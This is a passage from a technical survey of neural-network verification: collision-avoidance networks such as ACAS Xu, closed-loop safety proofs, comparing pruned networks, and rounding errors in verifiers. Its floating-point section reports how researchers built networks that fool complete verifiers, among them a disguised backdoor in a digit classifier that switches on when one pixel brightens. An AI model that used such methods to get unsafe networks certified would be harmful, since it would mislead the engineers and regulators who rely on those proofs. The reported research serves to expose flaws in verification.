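In one example, the ownship and the intruder are both in level flight, with the intruder 150 feet above and τ = 10 seconds. The system advises a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Accelerating to that rate at 8 feet per second squared, the ownship rises 211 feet in the 10 seconds and ends up only 61 feet above the intruder, so the advisory is not safe.

But the system can change its advice one second later. If it then advises a strengthened descent of 1,500 feet per minute, the ownship ends up about 320 feet below the intruder. The first advisory was therefore "safeable", meaning that it was safe already or the next advisory could still make it so. To allow for pilots who climb or descend faster than required, Julian and colleagues follow the two most extreme paths during the first second. They also assume that the aircraft may never regain horizontal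 separation, so the vertical gap has to last.

If the system gives a safeable advisory whenever one exists, an encounter that starts with a safeable advisory available will always have one. Verification therefore checks that no network gives an unsafeable advisory when a safeable one is available.

### Turning curves into queries

Reluplex accepts only linear conditions, but accelerating aircraft follow parabolas. Julian and colleagues made three changes:

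1. They divided the ownship's climb rates into 100 ranges, each 2 feet per second wide, and used the worst climb rate in each range.
2. They replaced each curve with straight segments, placed so that the unsafeable region could only grow.
3. They cut the region into thin slices of τ, each with one straight lower limit and one straight upper limit on h.

For the advisory "climb", a query then asks whether any input satisfies

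τ₁ ≤ τ ≤ τ₂
v₁ ≤ v ≤ v₂
p₁τ + q₁ ≤ h ≤ p₂τ + q₂
y_climb ≥ yⱼ for every other advisory j.

The first three lines describe a slice where climbing is unsafeable and something else is not. The last line makes "climb" the winner.

Reluplex solved 42,032 such queries in 11 hours on nine threads. It returned UNSAT for 38,075 and found a violation in each of the other 3,957 (9.4%). All nine networks had violations. In about two thirds of the violations, the unsafeable advisory was "clear of conflict", sometimes with a collision only seconds away.

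The straight segments don't seem to cause the violations. For one network, Julian and colleagues repeated the queries with segments from 0.125 to 2 seconds long, and with the unsafeable region slightly too small as well as slightly too large. They found 1,476 violations every time.

Many violations come from a requirement that no trained network could meet exactly. In some situations, the region where climbing is unsafeable touches the region where descending is unsafeable at a single point. The network would have to switch from one advisory to the other exactly there, and a small error on either side would cause a violation. Julian and colleagues suggest working with regions where at least two advisories are safeable, which would leave room for the switch.

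### A guarantee without a time limit

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, searched for inputs where a VerticalCAS network breaks a rule for choosing advisories. Earlier researchers had proved the rule safe for an unlimited time, using a logic for programs that control moving objects. An ordinary verifier finds candidate inputs with linear approximations, and an exact solver then checks the original curved conditions on the linear piece of the network that contains each candidate.

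The analysis covered eight networks for intruders in level flight. The two used after the advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" never broke the rule, and each proof took about 20 minutes. For "do not climb", the exact check was essential because the linear approximation alone had produced false counterexamples. The other six networks broke the rule, and listing all their violations took four to five and a half hours per network. The violations filled almost 114,000 regions in total. In one of these regions, the network reverses a climb into a descent, and a near collision follows six seconds later.

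The two positive results do not show that the system is safe, because another network takes over as soon as the advisory changes. The analysis also leaves out all "clear of conflict" advisories, which accounted for most of the violations Julian and colleagues had found.

### A network that had already flown

The ACAS Xu and VerticalCAS networks imitate a table of scores. Engineers trained another collision-avoidance network by reinforcement learning, using rewards and penalties in simulated encounters, and flew it in a controlled experiment with two small aeroplanes. Its only output is the turn rate, so the comparison is with a constant, zero. The aircraft turns right when the output is above zero and left when it is below.

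Training penalised the network for letting the aircraft get closer than 2,000 metres. Researchers used the verifier Marabou to examine what it does at exactly that distance. If the gap never shrinks there, the aircraft can never cross the limit. The gap changes at the rate

vᵢ cos α − vₒ cos φ,

where vᵢ and vₒ are the speeds of the intruder and the ownship, and α and φ are the angles between their headings and the line from the ownship to the intruder. The queries covered equal speeds and headings that differ by less than 3 degrees, because the ownship can turn by up to 3 degrees in a second and its choice then decides whether the gap shrinks. For every direction of the intruder that the researchers sampled, Marabou found an input where the network made the wrong choice.

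The network also behaved unexpectedly in five of six typical situations, including a head-on approach and an intruder overtaking from behind. In a robustness test, changing the rescaled inputs by just 0.02 could switch the network's output from a strong left turn to a right turn. The researchers think the simulated encounters rarely reached such conditions, so the network had little chance to learn from them. If so, real flights might rarely reach them either. The queries show what the network would do in these states, but not whether an aircraft starting far away could reach them.

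### Following every possible encounter

A closed-loop analysis settles that question by starting with a set of possible positions and moving the whole set through time:

1. Find every advisory that can win somewhere in the set.
2. Divide the set into parts, one for each winning advisory.
3. Move each part forward to the next decision, with the ownship turning as its advisory requires.
4. Stop if any part contains a near collision. Otherwise, repeat with each part, using the network that belongs to its latest advisory.

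If two advisories are possible in every part, the number of parts doubles at each step and reaches 512 at the tenth. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues show in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* why each part must stay paired with its own advisory. If a program tries every advisory on every part, the number of sets in their example reaches 781,250.

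Two verifiers that use star sets, nnenum and NNV, both proved ten ACAS Xu encounters safe. In each encounter, the aircraft are at the same altitude and the ownship can start anywhere in an area 10,000 feet by 400 feet. nnenum was about 800 times faster than NNV, partly because it splits sets only where necessary. nnenum also replaces the aircraft's curved motion with a local linear model based on simulations, so its proofs depend on the accuracy of that model.

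Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, covered every direction from which an intruder can enter a circle of 8,000 feet, at one pair of speeds. They limited the number of parts to five at a time. Whenever there were more, the program replaced the two closest parts that shared an advisory with one box enclosing both. Such boxes include states the aircraft can never reach, and a near collision among those states makes the proof fail. The analysis succeeded for 90.3% of the starting states, but for only about 75% of those where the intruder approached from the front left or front right. The remaining starting states may also be safe.

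Using fixed cells also stops the growth. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) divided the whole space of encounters into cells and used ReluVal to find which advisories the network can give in each. They then marked, second by second, the cells that the aircraft can reach. The number of marked cells cannot exceed the total, and once the marked set stops changing, the result holds for all later times. They used this method to prove that smaller VerticalCAS networks are safe, along with HorizontalCAS, a similar system for turns.

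In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues applied the method to a prototype for small drones. A grid of 6.9 million cells was too coarse for a proof, but one of 34.6 million was enough. They also tested whether the networks gave the expected advisory throughout sampled regions around the training data. One network did so in only 67% of the volume, yet the closed-loop proof still succeeded, because whether an advisory is right at one instant does not necessarily determine whether the aircraft collide.

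### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran searched backward from near collisions. They changed the system so that it rounds positions, speeds and headings before running a network. The network then has only finitely many possible inputs, and a program can run it on each one. From every possible near collision, the program steps back one second at a time and keeps only the earlier states in which the network would have given the required advisory. If it reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete path to a near collision. If every path ends before reaching such a state, the rounded system is safe.

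The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and replaying the encounters without rounding produced collisions in the original system too. In one of them, the ownship was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it when the network turned it back. In another, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range.

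Collisions were rare in random simulations. With both aircraft at the same altitude, batches of 1.5 million simulations produced an average of 17 collisions, nearly all involving a slow ownship and a very fast intruder. When the altitude difference could change, most batches produced none.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. However, the proof does not cover the original networks, and it checks the distance only once a second. At a closing speed of 2,000 feet per second, an intruder crosses the 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second, so the proof could miss a collision between two checks. This does not affect the collisions they found.

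| Analysis | System | Speeds | Cases | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | ACAS Xu, same altitude | One pair per encounter | 10 encounters | All safe | 172 seconds each (nnenum), 39 hours each (NNV) |
| Clavière and colleagues | ACAS Xu, same altitude | One pair | 198,764 starting sets | 90.3% safe, the rest undecided | 12 days |
| Julian and Kochenderfer | VerticalCAS, level intruder | Range of climb rates | 653,600 cells | Safe | 5.5 processor-hours |
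| Julian and Kochenderfer | HorizontalCAS | One pair | 74.1 million cells | Safe | 227 processor-hours |
| Irfan and colleagues | Small-drone prototype | One pair | 34.6 million cells | Safe | About 4 hours per network |
| Bak and Tran | ACAS Xu, rounded inputs | Full range | 1.27 million sets of collision states | Collisions found | Usually under a minute |
| Bak and Tran | ACAS Xu, rounded inputs | Fast ownship only | 3.7 million sets of collision states | Safe | 32 minutes |

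The times for the three grid analyses cover only the network queries.

### Pilots, sensors and the other aircraft

All the "safe" results in the table assume perfect sensors, an immediate response to each advisory and an intruder that does not turn. Julian and Kochenderfer relaxed these assumptions one at a time. The VerticalCAS proof still held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but not by 6. When the pilot could take up to three seconds to respond, near collisions became reachable, because the network kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still following an older advisory. Adding a simple rule that blocks a second reversal made the proof hold again.

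The HorizontalCAS proof tolerated less error, failing as soon as the turn rates could vary slightly. After Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the networks to give warnings more readily, the proof held with an error of 0.2 degrees per second in the turn rates of both aircraft. With position errors of up to 5%, ReluVal took about a hundred times longer and the proof failed. Many cells then allowed both "strong left" and "strong right", so the analysis could not rule out endless reversals.

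These failures do not show that the aircraft would collide, since the cells also include impossible paths. But no advice can guarantee safety against every intruder, because one that is faster than the ownship and turns towards it at every step can always catch it. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) simulated intruders that turn at a constant rate without aiming at the ownship. Over the full range of speeds and headings, collisions rose from 0.0008% of encounters to between 0.04% and 0.06%. They proposed test problems with turning intruders, position errors of 100 feet, inexact turns and delays of up to a quarter of a second. They thought the tools of the time could not solve even the full problem with a straight-flying intruder and perfect sensors.

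In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) avoid the closed-loop question by making the system reproduce the original table. They run each network on every grid point of the table and store the points where it gives the wrong advisory. In flight, the system looks up the stored points first and uses the network for the rest, so it matches the table at every grid point. The best networks get at least 97% of the points right, so the stored list is short.

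This removes the network's own mistakes at those points, but the table's advice still has to keep the aircraft apart. Irfan and colleagues analyzed the table as well as the networks. With turn errors of up to 0.1 degrees per second, they could prove a separation of 819 feet for the networks but only 410 feet for the table, which is less than the required 500 feet.

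## Comparing two networks: where their top outputs disagree

A program can compare a network with a lookup table by running the network on every grid point, as Christensen and colleagues did. Engineers often have to compare two networks, where there is no finite list of points to check. They prune trained networks by removing weights or neurons, quantise them by storing numbers with fewer digits, and retrain them on new data. Each step produces a new network, and proofs about the old one do not automatically apply to it. But if both networks have the same top output at every input in a region, every proof about which output is largest there also holds for the new network.

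Let f be the old network and g the new one. They disagree somewhere in the region C if, for some output i, an x in C satisfies

fᵢ(x) ≥ fⱼ(x) for every j, and gₖ(x) > gᵢ(x) for some k.

Both networks receive the same x. Five outputs give 20 pairs of an old winner i and a new rival k. If all 20 queries return UNSAT, the networks are "Top-1 equivalent" on C. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding a violation is NP-complete, like the existence query for a single network.

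In the three-neuron network from earlier, for example, the margin is h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃ − 1, and pruning h₁ leaves 2h₂ + 2h₃ − 1. The new margin is lower by h₁, which is never negative, so pruning can only turn wins for y₁ into wins for y₂. This happens in a triangle with corners (0, 0.5), (−1, 0.5) and (−1, 1/6), which fills 1/24 of the square, or about 4%. At (−1, 0.4), for example, the margin falls from 0.7 to −0.2. The old margin was never above 1 in the triangle.

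### Why separate bounds are wasteful

Joining the two networks into one large network with a shared input lets an ordinary verifier answer the query. But the verifier relaxes each half separately, so the errors add up even if the halves are almost identical.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, illustrate this with two identical copies of the network

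ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

where both inputs range from 0 to 1. They describe the possible values with zonotopes. A zonotope is a star set whose only conditions are that each coordinate of α lies between −1 and 1. It encloses an undecided ReLU between two parallel lines, and a new coordinate of α represents the position between them.

The second neuron is undecided, so each copy gets a new coordinate of its own. These coordinates don't cancel when one copy is subtracted from the other, so the outputs appear to differ by anything from −0.5 to 0.5, although the true difference is zero. The published range is −1 to 1 because the example uses an error term twice as large as necessary.

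Differential verification avoids this by also bounding the difference between each neuron and its counterpart, layer by layer. Here the difference is zero at the input and at every layer after it.

### One layer with small numbers

Suppose the old network computes 2·ReLU(x − y) and retraining changes it to 1.9·ReLU(x − 0.9y), where x and y range from 0 to 1. Let h and h′ be the values of the old and new hidden neurons.

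1. **Sums.** The inputs are the same, so only the change in weights matters. The old sum minus the new one is −0.1y, which lies between −0.1 and 0.
2. **ReLU.** A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or moves them further apart. The difference h − h′ therefore also lies between −0.1 and 0.
3. **Output.** The difference 2h − 1.9h′ equals 2(h − h′) + 0.1h′. The first part lies between −0.2 and 0 and the second between 0 and 0.1, so the total lies between −0.2 and 0.1.

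The exact range is −0.19 to 0.1. Separate zonotopes give −1 to 1, and plain intervals give −1.9 to 2.

Step 3 is an instance of a general rule. If the old layer has weights W and biases b, and the new one has W′ and b′, the difference between their sums is

W(h − h′) + (W − W′)h′ + (b − b′).

The first term carries forward the differences from earlier layers, and the other two add those from the current layer. The middle term contains h′, so the verifier still needs bounds on the individual networks. VeryDiff, Teuber and colleagues' tool, calculates all three sets of bounds together. It requires the two networks to have the same number of layers, but it can pad a narrower layer with zeros.

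### Similar scores do not guarantee the same winner

Bounds on the differences can directly prove that no score changes by more than some tolerance τ. This is a different property from Top-1 equivalence. If two scores change from 5.1 and 5.0 to 5.0 and 5.1, each moves by only 0.1 but the winner changes.

If each score differs by at most τ between the two networks, the margin between two scores can differ by at most 2τ, because one score can fall by τ while the other rises by τ. Any output that leads by more than 2τ in one network therefore also leads in the other. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this rule to transfer a robustness proof from a small pruned network to the original. Bounding the change in the margin directly can give a tighter bound. In the three-neuron example, pruning changes y₁ by up to 1.5 and leaves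 y₂ unchanged, so the margin falls by at most 1.5, while the rule gives a bound of 3.

This does not settle Top-1 equivalence where the old network's top output leads by very little. If the margin may fall by 0.1, a lead of 0.05 does not guarantee that the top output stays the same. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking differences between the networks slowed down proofs of Top-1 equivalence. On large input regions, Top-1 equivalence is usually false because pruning almost always moves the boundary between decision regions slightly.

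### Agreement where the old network is confident

Teuber and colleagues therefore require the same winner only where the old network is confident. Classifiers commonly turn their scores into confidences with the softmax function,

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(fₙ)).

The confidences are positive and add up to 1. For a threshold δ of at least 0.5 but below 1, the new network must choose output i wherever the old network has pᵢ ≥ δ.

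Softmax is not linear, but it depends only on the margins. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(fᵢ) gives

1/pᵢ = 1 + the sum of exp(−mᵢⱼ) over all rivals j.

If pᵢ is at least δ, that sum is at most (1 − δ)/δ. Its terms are all positive, so each one is at most (1 − δ)/δ too, which means

mᵢⱼ ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)) for every rival j.

With two outputs, this margin condition is equivalent to the confidence threshold. With more outputs, it also admits some inputs with confidence below the threshold, because several other outputs may each be below the top one by only the required margin. The table shows the lowest confidence an input can have and still meet the condition.

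| Threshold δ | Required margin | Two outputs | Five outputs | Ten outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 90% | 69% | 50% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99% | 96% | 92% |

The approximation is safe for proofs because it includes every input that meets the threshold. But a counterexample might fall below the threshold, so the verifier has to check it by running the networks.

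In the three-neuron example, pruning lowers the margin by at most 1.5. A margin of 1.5 corresponds to a confidence of about 82%, so the two networks must agree wherever the old network is at least that confident. The exact threshold is lower, about 73%, because the old margin never exceeds 1 in the triangle where the winner changes.

For larger networks, VeryDiff solves a linear program for each pair of a top output in the old network and a rival output in the new one. The program maximises the rival's lead in the new network, subject to the required margin in the old network and the bounds on the differences. If the maximum is zero or less for every pair, the networks have the same top output wherever the old one meets the margin. Otherwise, VeryDiff tests the input it found and, if that is not a real counterexample, splits the input box in two. VeryDiff is not complete, because it never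 splits on neurons.

### Results on pruned networks

The particle-jet classifiers come from CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where physicists have to identify sprays of particles in real time. Pruning is useful there because it can make networks smaller and faster. The original network has 16 inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs and five classes. Teuber and colleagues compared it with pruned and retrained versions on boxes that extend a number of standard deviations along each input. These boxes are much larger than the usual small box around one example. They also tested pruned networks for ACAS Xu and handwritten digits.

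| Networks | Requirement | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Median speed-up of VeryDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Scores within a tolerance | 150 | 121 | 15 times |
| Digits | Scores within a tolerance | 352 | 175 | 517 times |
| Particle jets | Same winner where confident | 77 | 18 | 325 times |

The speed-ups cover only queries that both tools solved, so the particle-jet speed-up is based on at most 18 queries. The speed-up for digits may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent 80% of its time refining bounds on individual neurons. The number of proofs is stronger evidence than the speed-ups that tracking differences helps. For the digits, α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples, while VeryDiff found 62.

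Some of the proved guarantees are also very weak. α,β-CROWN proved agreement for ten of the jet networks. VeryDiff proved it at a lower threshold for seven of these, but for the other three both tools needed a threshold of 1 − 10⁻⁷. At that threshold, the old network's top output has to exceed every other output by about 16.

The method works best when the weights have changed little. Large changes and many undecided neurons loosen the bounds on the differences. *MUC-G4* (2025) also uses the similarity between networks, but by reusing parts of the old network's proof, namely the combinations of neuron states it ruled out, to check the same property on the new one. These combinations remained valid more often after quantisation than after pruning, probably because quantisation leaves more neurons in the same state. However, the overall speed was disappointing, largely because the method used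 a conventional linear-programming solver, according to the paper.

### Both networks may be wrong

A new network proven equivalent to an old one repeats the old one's mistakes. A pruned set of ACAS Xu networks that always gave the same advice as the originals would lead to the same near collisions that Bak and Tran found. The confidence condition does not remove this problem, because the old network can be highly confident and wrong, and the new network must then make the same mistake.

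A disagreement can also be an improvement. If engineers retrain a network to remove a violation, the new version has to disagree with the old one at the inputs the engineers wanted to fix. An equivalence query finds such inputs but cannot determine which network is right. To determine that, engineers need a separate requirement or a trusted source, such as the original lookup table.

### One network run on two inputs

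A verifier can also compare a network with itself by running two copies on different inputs. Boetius and Leue (2023) use this method in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* to check hyperproperties, which are properties that relate several runs.

| Property | Inputs to the two runs | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | The same, except that one input is higher in the second run | A chosen output is not higher in the second run |
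| Equal treatment | The same, except for a sensitive attribute | The winner is the same |
| Global robustness | Any two inputs within ε of each other | No score changes by more than a set limit |

A small hand-built network in front of the copies generates the related inputs, and another behind them computes a number that is zero or more exactly when the requirement holds. An existing verifier can then treat the whole construction as a single network. If the sensitive attribute has more than two possible values, the construction needs one copy for each value.

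As printed, the formula for monotonicity lets all the other inputs differ between the two runs, so a network could satisfy it only if the chosen output depended on a single input. The formula should require the two runs to share every other input.

Equal treatment is also a weak test of fairness. Boetius and Leue point out that a network passes automatically if it never receives the sensitive attribute, even though withholding it is known not to ensure fairness in practice. Other inputs, such as a postcode, may reveal much of the same information.

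Athavale and colleagues define global robustness by which class scores highest instead of by the scores themselves, and use confidence to exclude pairs of close inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary. They compare two versions of the property. The asymmetric version requires both inputs to have the same top class if the network is confident on at least one of them, while the symmetric version requires this only if the network is confident on both. Suppose a network labels a picture "dog" with 95% confidence, and a small change to the picture makes the label "cat" with 60% confidence. With a threshold of 80%, this pair violates the asymmetric version but not the symmetric one. The symmetric version makes sense if the system passes uncertain cases to a person.

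Their verifier, TwoSafe, adapts differential verification to this problem. The weights are now identical and the inputs differ, so it writes each pair of inputs as a shared part plus two small independent parts. For an input from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, the pair is

x = 0.5 + 0.45α + 0.05β
y = 0.5 + 0.45α + 0.05γ,

where α, β and γ each range from −1 to 1. This covers every pair in the range that differs by at most 0.1, and no others. To refine its bounds, TwoSafe halves the range of α, β or γ. Cutting the input range at 0.5 and checking the two halves separately would miss pairs such as 0.49 and 0.51.

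The table shows the lowest confidence threshold at which TwoSafe proved each version within two hours. The thresholds tested ranged from 60% to 99%.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle jets | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 90% | 80% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 70% | 60% |
| Human activity from sensor data | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 60% | 60% |
| Human activity from sensor data | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 99% | 90% |

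Earlier work on this property handled at most 15 ReLUs. The proofs for the activity classifier are the most impressive, because they cover its whole normalised input range and took seconds without any splitting. At ε = 0.01 and a threshold of 60%, TwoSafe found a real counterexample to the symmetric version.

The ACAS Xu result means much less. It covers only the input region of property 2, where the intruder is distant and much slower, so the proof is not global in the usual sense. TwoSafe also found no input in that region for which the network reached the required confidence. If none exists, the property holds automatically. These networks were trained to imitate a table of scores, so there is little reason to expect high softmax confidences from them.

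### What VNN-LIB 2.0 added

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB allowed only one network per query, with one input list and one output list, so users had to merge two networks into one file before comparing them. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is not the one that runs in the finished system, and that merging prevents a solver from sharing bounds between copies of a network.

Version 2.0 allows several networks in one query. Suppose someone has retrained the thermostat network from earlier and wants to know whether the old version ever ranks "heat" first where the new one does not. After the line with the version number, the query is:

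```
(declare-network old
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [3]))

(declare-network new
  (isomorphic-to old)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [3]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (== X[0] U[0]) (== X[1] U[1])))

(assert (and (>= Y[0] Y[1]) (>= Y[0] Y[2])))
(assert (or (> V[1] V[0]) (> V[2] V[0])))
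```

The `isomorphic-to` line specifies that the networks have the same structure but possibly different weights, so the solver can match up their neurons. For two runs of one network, `equal-to` replaces `isomorphic-to` and means that both declarations use the same file. A global robustness query would also limit the difference between X and U instead of making them equal.

The language has addition, subtraction and multiplication but no exponentials, so a query cannot include a softmax threshold directly, but it can use a condition on margins. For 90% confidence, the first comparison between old scores becomes `(>= (- Y[0] Y[1]) 2.197)`, and the second changes in the same way. The exact value is ln 9, rounded down here so that the condition does not exclude any input that meets the threshold.

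VNN-LIB 2.0 can also refer to the values of hidden neurons. A solver does not have to support all of this, and can report, for example, that it accepts only one network. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the regular track had a 2.0 version. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could read most of these and fell back on version 1.0 when a benchmark contained something they did not support. The organisers plan to use only version 2.0 next year.

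Number types can still complicate a comparison with a quantised network. VNN-LIB 2.0 does not convert between types, so a query cannot equate a 32-bit input of one network with an 8-bit input of the other. Declaring everything as `real` avoids the mismatch, but the solver may then ignore the rounding that quantisation introduces when the network runs.

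## When an exact answer is wrong: rounding errors and checkable proofs

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over the real numbers. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds the result of almost every operation, so even the order of additions can change the result. The deployed network therefore computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof. Verifiers usually calculate with rounded numbers too, so they can also make mistakes about the real-number formula. Rounding errors are normally tiny, but they can change the answer where two outputs are almost equal, or where someone has designed a network to magnify them.

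### How the order of addition can change the winner

Networks often run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. The effect is easier to see on an imaginary computer that keeps only three. Suppose that at some input

y₁ = 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4
y₂ = 101.

The exact value of y₁ is 101.6, which is larger than y₂. If the computer adds from left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds this to 100, and does the same three more times. The computed y₁ is then 100, which is smaller than y₂. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.6 and then 101.6, which rounds to 102, so y₁ is again larger.

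The same thing happens with ordinary numbers on real computers. In 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. An output computed in the first order would exceed another output fixed at 0.6, but in the second order it would equal it.

The software library usually chooses the order of operations, and its choice can depend on the hardware. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) compared five ways of computing the same image classifier in PyTorch and found that their rounding errors usually differed. When they changed a single pixel by up to a millionth, the scores fluctuated irregularly, even though no ReLU switched on or off.

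*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) argues that a verifier should analyse the network as computers run it, with rounding and with the additions in any order. This is much harder than analysing the formula.

### Rounding inside the verifier

Reluplex can need millions of pivots on a large network, and each one rearranges the equations and rounds their coefficients. Exact fractions would avoid the errors, but Katz and colleagues note that exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, so they used 64-bit numbers. After every 5,000 pivots, the program put its current values into the original equations and added up the discrepancies. If the total exceeded 10⁻⁶, it rebuilt the current equations from the original ones in a shorter series of pivots. Most experiments needed at most two such rebuilds.

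Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence in the results but "does not guarantee soundness". An error below the threshold can still, for example, push a variable's lower bound just past its upper bound, so that the solver closes a branch that contains a solution. Rounding affected published answers, as the two false counterexamples for property 2 showed. A false UNSAT is harder to catch, because it comes with no input to check.

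### Images that a verifier wrongly called safe

Jia and Rinard looked for false proofs systematically. They used MIPVerify, the program in which Tjeng and colleagues implemented their exact mixed-integer method, and two small image classifiers. Their search has three steps:

1. Take a picture around which MIPVerify proves the network robust, and darken it until the proof only just succeeds.
2. Use the verifier to find the picture in the allowed box where the right class has the smallest lead.
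3. Make tiny random changes to that picture without leaving the box, keeping those that reduce the lead, until another class wins when the network actually runs.

They tried this on 32 handwritten digits and 32 photographs with each of the five implementations, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found a picture that the network mislabelled inside a box that MIPVerify had declared safe.

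| Implementation | Digits (of 32) | Photographs (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm is faster than the others but less accurate, which probably explains its high counts. The overall rate of 26% is strong evidence that an attacker who can choose the inputs can find false proofs. It is not an estimate of how often MIPVerify is wrong about ordinary pictures, because the first step deliberately moves each picture to the edge of what the verifier can prove.

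CROWN, which is incomplete, was harder to fool. It proved robustness around 29 of the 32 original digits but around none of the darkened ones, because its loose bounds need a larger lead. An attacker who can also choose the weights can still fool it. Jia and Rinard built a network with one score fixed at 10⁻⁷ and another that is always zero in exact arithmetic. CROWN reported that the fixed score is always higher, but rounding errors raised the other score above it in all five implementations. Multiplying both scores by ten million makes such a tiny difference look normal.

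### A switch made of rounding error

Zombori and colleagues designed a network whose behaviour changes completely with the order of addition. Its input x runs from 0 to 1, and its main neurons are

A = ReLU(x − 0.5)
B = ReLU(1 − 3A)
C = ReLU(ωB − ω + 1),

where ω is a huge number such as 2⁵⁴. If x is at most 0.5, then A is 0, B is 1 and C is ω − ω + 1, which equals 1. Just above 0.5, B falls below 1 and C drops to 0. The first output wins where C is 1, so it should win on half of the input range.

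If the computer adds the 1 last, it gets the right answer, which gives the first output half of the range. If it adds the 1 to ω before subtracting ω, the 1 is lost to rounding, because neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers just above 2⁵⁴ are four apart. C is then zero everywhere, so the first output never wins and its share is zero.

The attack assumes that the finished system adds the 1 last, but MIPVerify passes the problem to a general-purpose solver that rearranges the sums. Zombori and colleagues asked whether any input in the range gets a different label from x = 0.75. They made 8,500 versions of the network by varying ω and the slope of B, and tried each with three solvers. The correct answer is yes, but the solvers returned no every time.

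An inspector would notice a weight of 2⁵⁴, so Zombori and colleagues spread it over 20 or 50 layers. With 20 layers, a typical weight is only about 6.5. With ω = 2⁵⁴, between 92% and 99% of these disguised networks still fooled all three solvers, and with larger ω all of them did. Such a switch can also serve as a backdoor in an ordinary digit classifier, and the verifier misses it. The backdoor can stay inactive until the top left pixel, which is black in every picture in the dataset, becomes slightly brighter.

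Changing the weights very slightly defeats this attack, presumably because the two huge terms no longer cancel. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible. An ordinary trained network is unlikely to contain such a switch by accident, so the danger is greatest when someone has a reason to get an unsafe network certified.

### Wrong answers in the competition

For most competition queries, nobody knows the right answer in advance. The exceptions are two benchmarks, one with planted counterexamples, based on the work of Zhou and colleagues, and one made from 3-SAT formulas. In 2026, NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on the planted counterexamples and α,β-CROWN gave one. On the 3-SAT formulas, Agate gave 42, SuperSimple 14 and CORA one.

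Ladner and colleagues count 955 wrong answers from Agate across the regular track, partly because of its bug, and 180 from all the other verifiers combined. Those others gave about 24,000 correct answers, so their error rate was about 0.7%. NeuralSAT and nnenum gave 140 of the 180 wrong answers on the benchmark of sentence classifiers.

The 180 errors include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, and some may come from ordinary bugs, so the total is a poor measure of how often rounding leads to a false proof. There could also be more false proofs than were counted, because a false UNSAT result goes unnoticed if no other verifier finds a counterexample and the correct answer is not already known.

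SobolBox shows that a tool can have few recorded errors without proving its answers. It searches for the highest and lowest outputs and reports UNSAT if no outputs within the range it finds would be a violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", since the search may have missed the true extremes. SobolBox still received credit for 204 UNSAT answers and had only two wrong answers of any kind.

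### What counts as a counterexample

When a verifier submits a counterexample, the organisers use only its input values and recompute the outputs with a standard program, ONNX Runtime. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the organisers do this because the supplied outputs were sometimes missing or different.

Until 2026, the organisers also accepted inputs and outputs that broke the query's conditions by a small fixed tolerance. This allowed for rounding, but it also changed the question. Take the three-neuron network and let both inputs vary by up to 0.34999 around (0.6, 0.6). The smallest margin is 1.4 − 4 × 0.34999 = 0.00004, so y₁ wins throughout and the correct answer to "can y₂ win or tie?" is UNSAT. With a tolerance of 0.0001, however, either of these inputs would pass as a counterexample:

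- (0.25, 0.25), where the outputs really do tie, but which lies 0.00001 outside the box
- (0.25001, 0.25001), which is inside the box, but where y₂ is still 0.00004 behind.

One verifier could prove the property and another could "refute" it, and the organisers would have to accept both answers.

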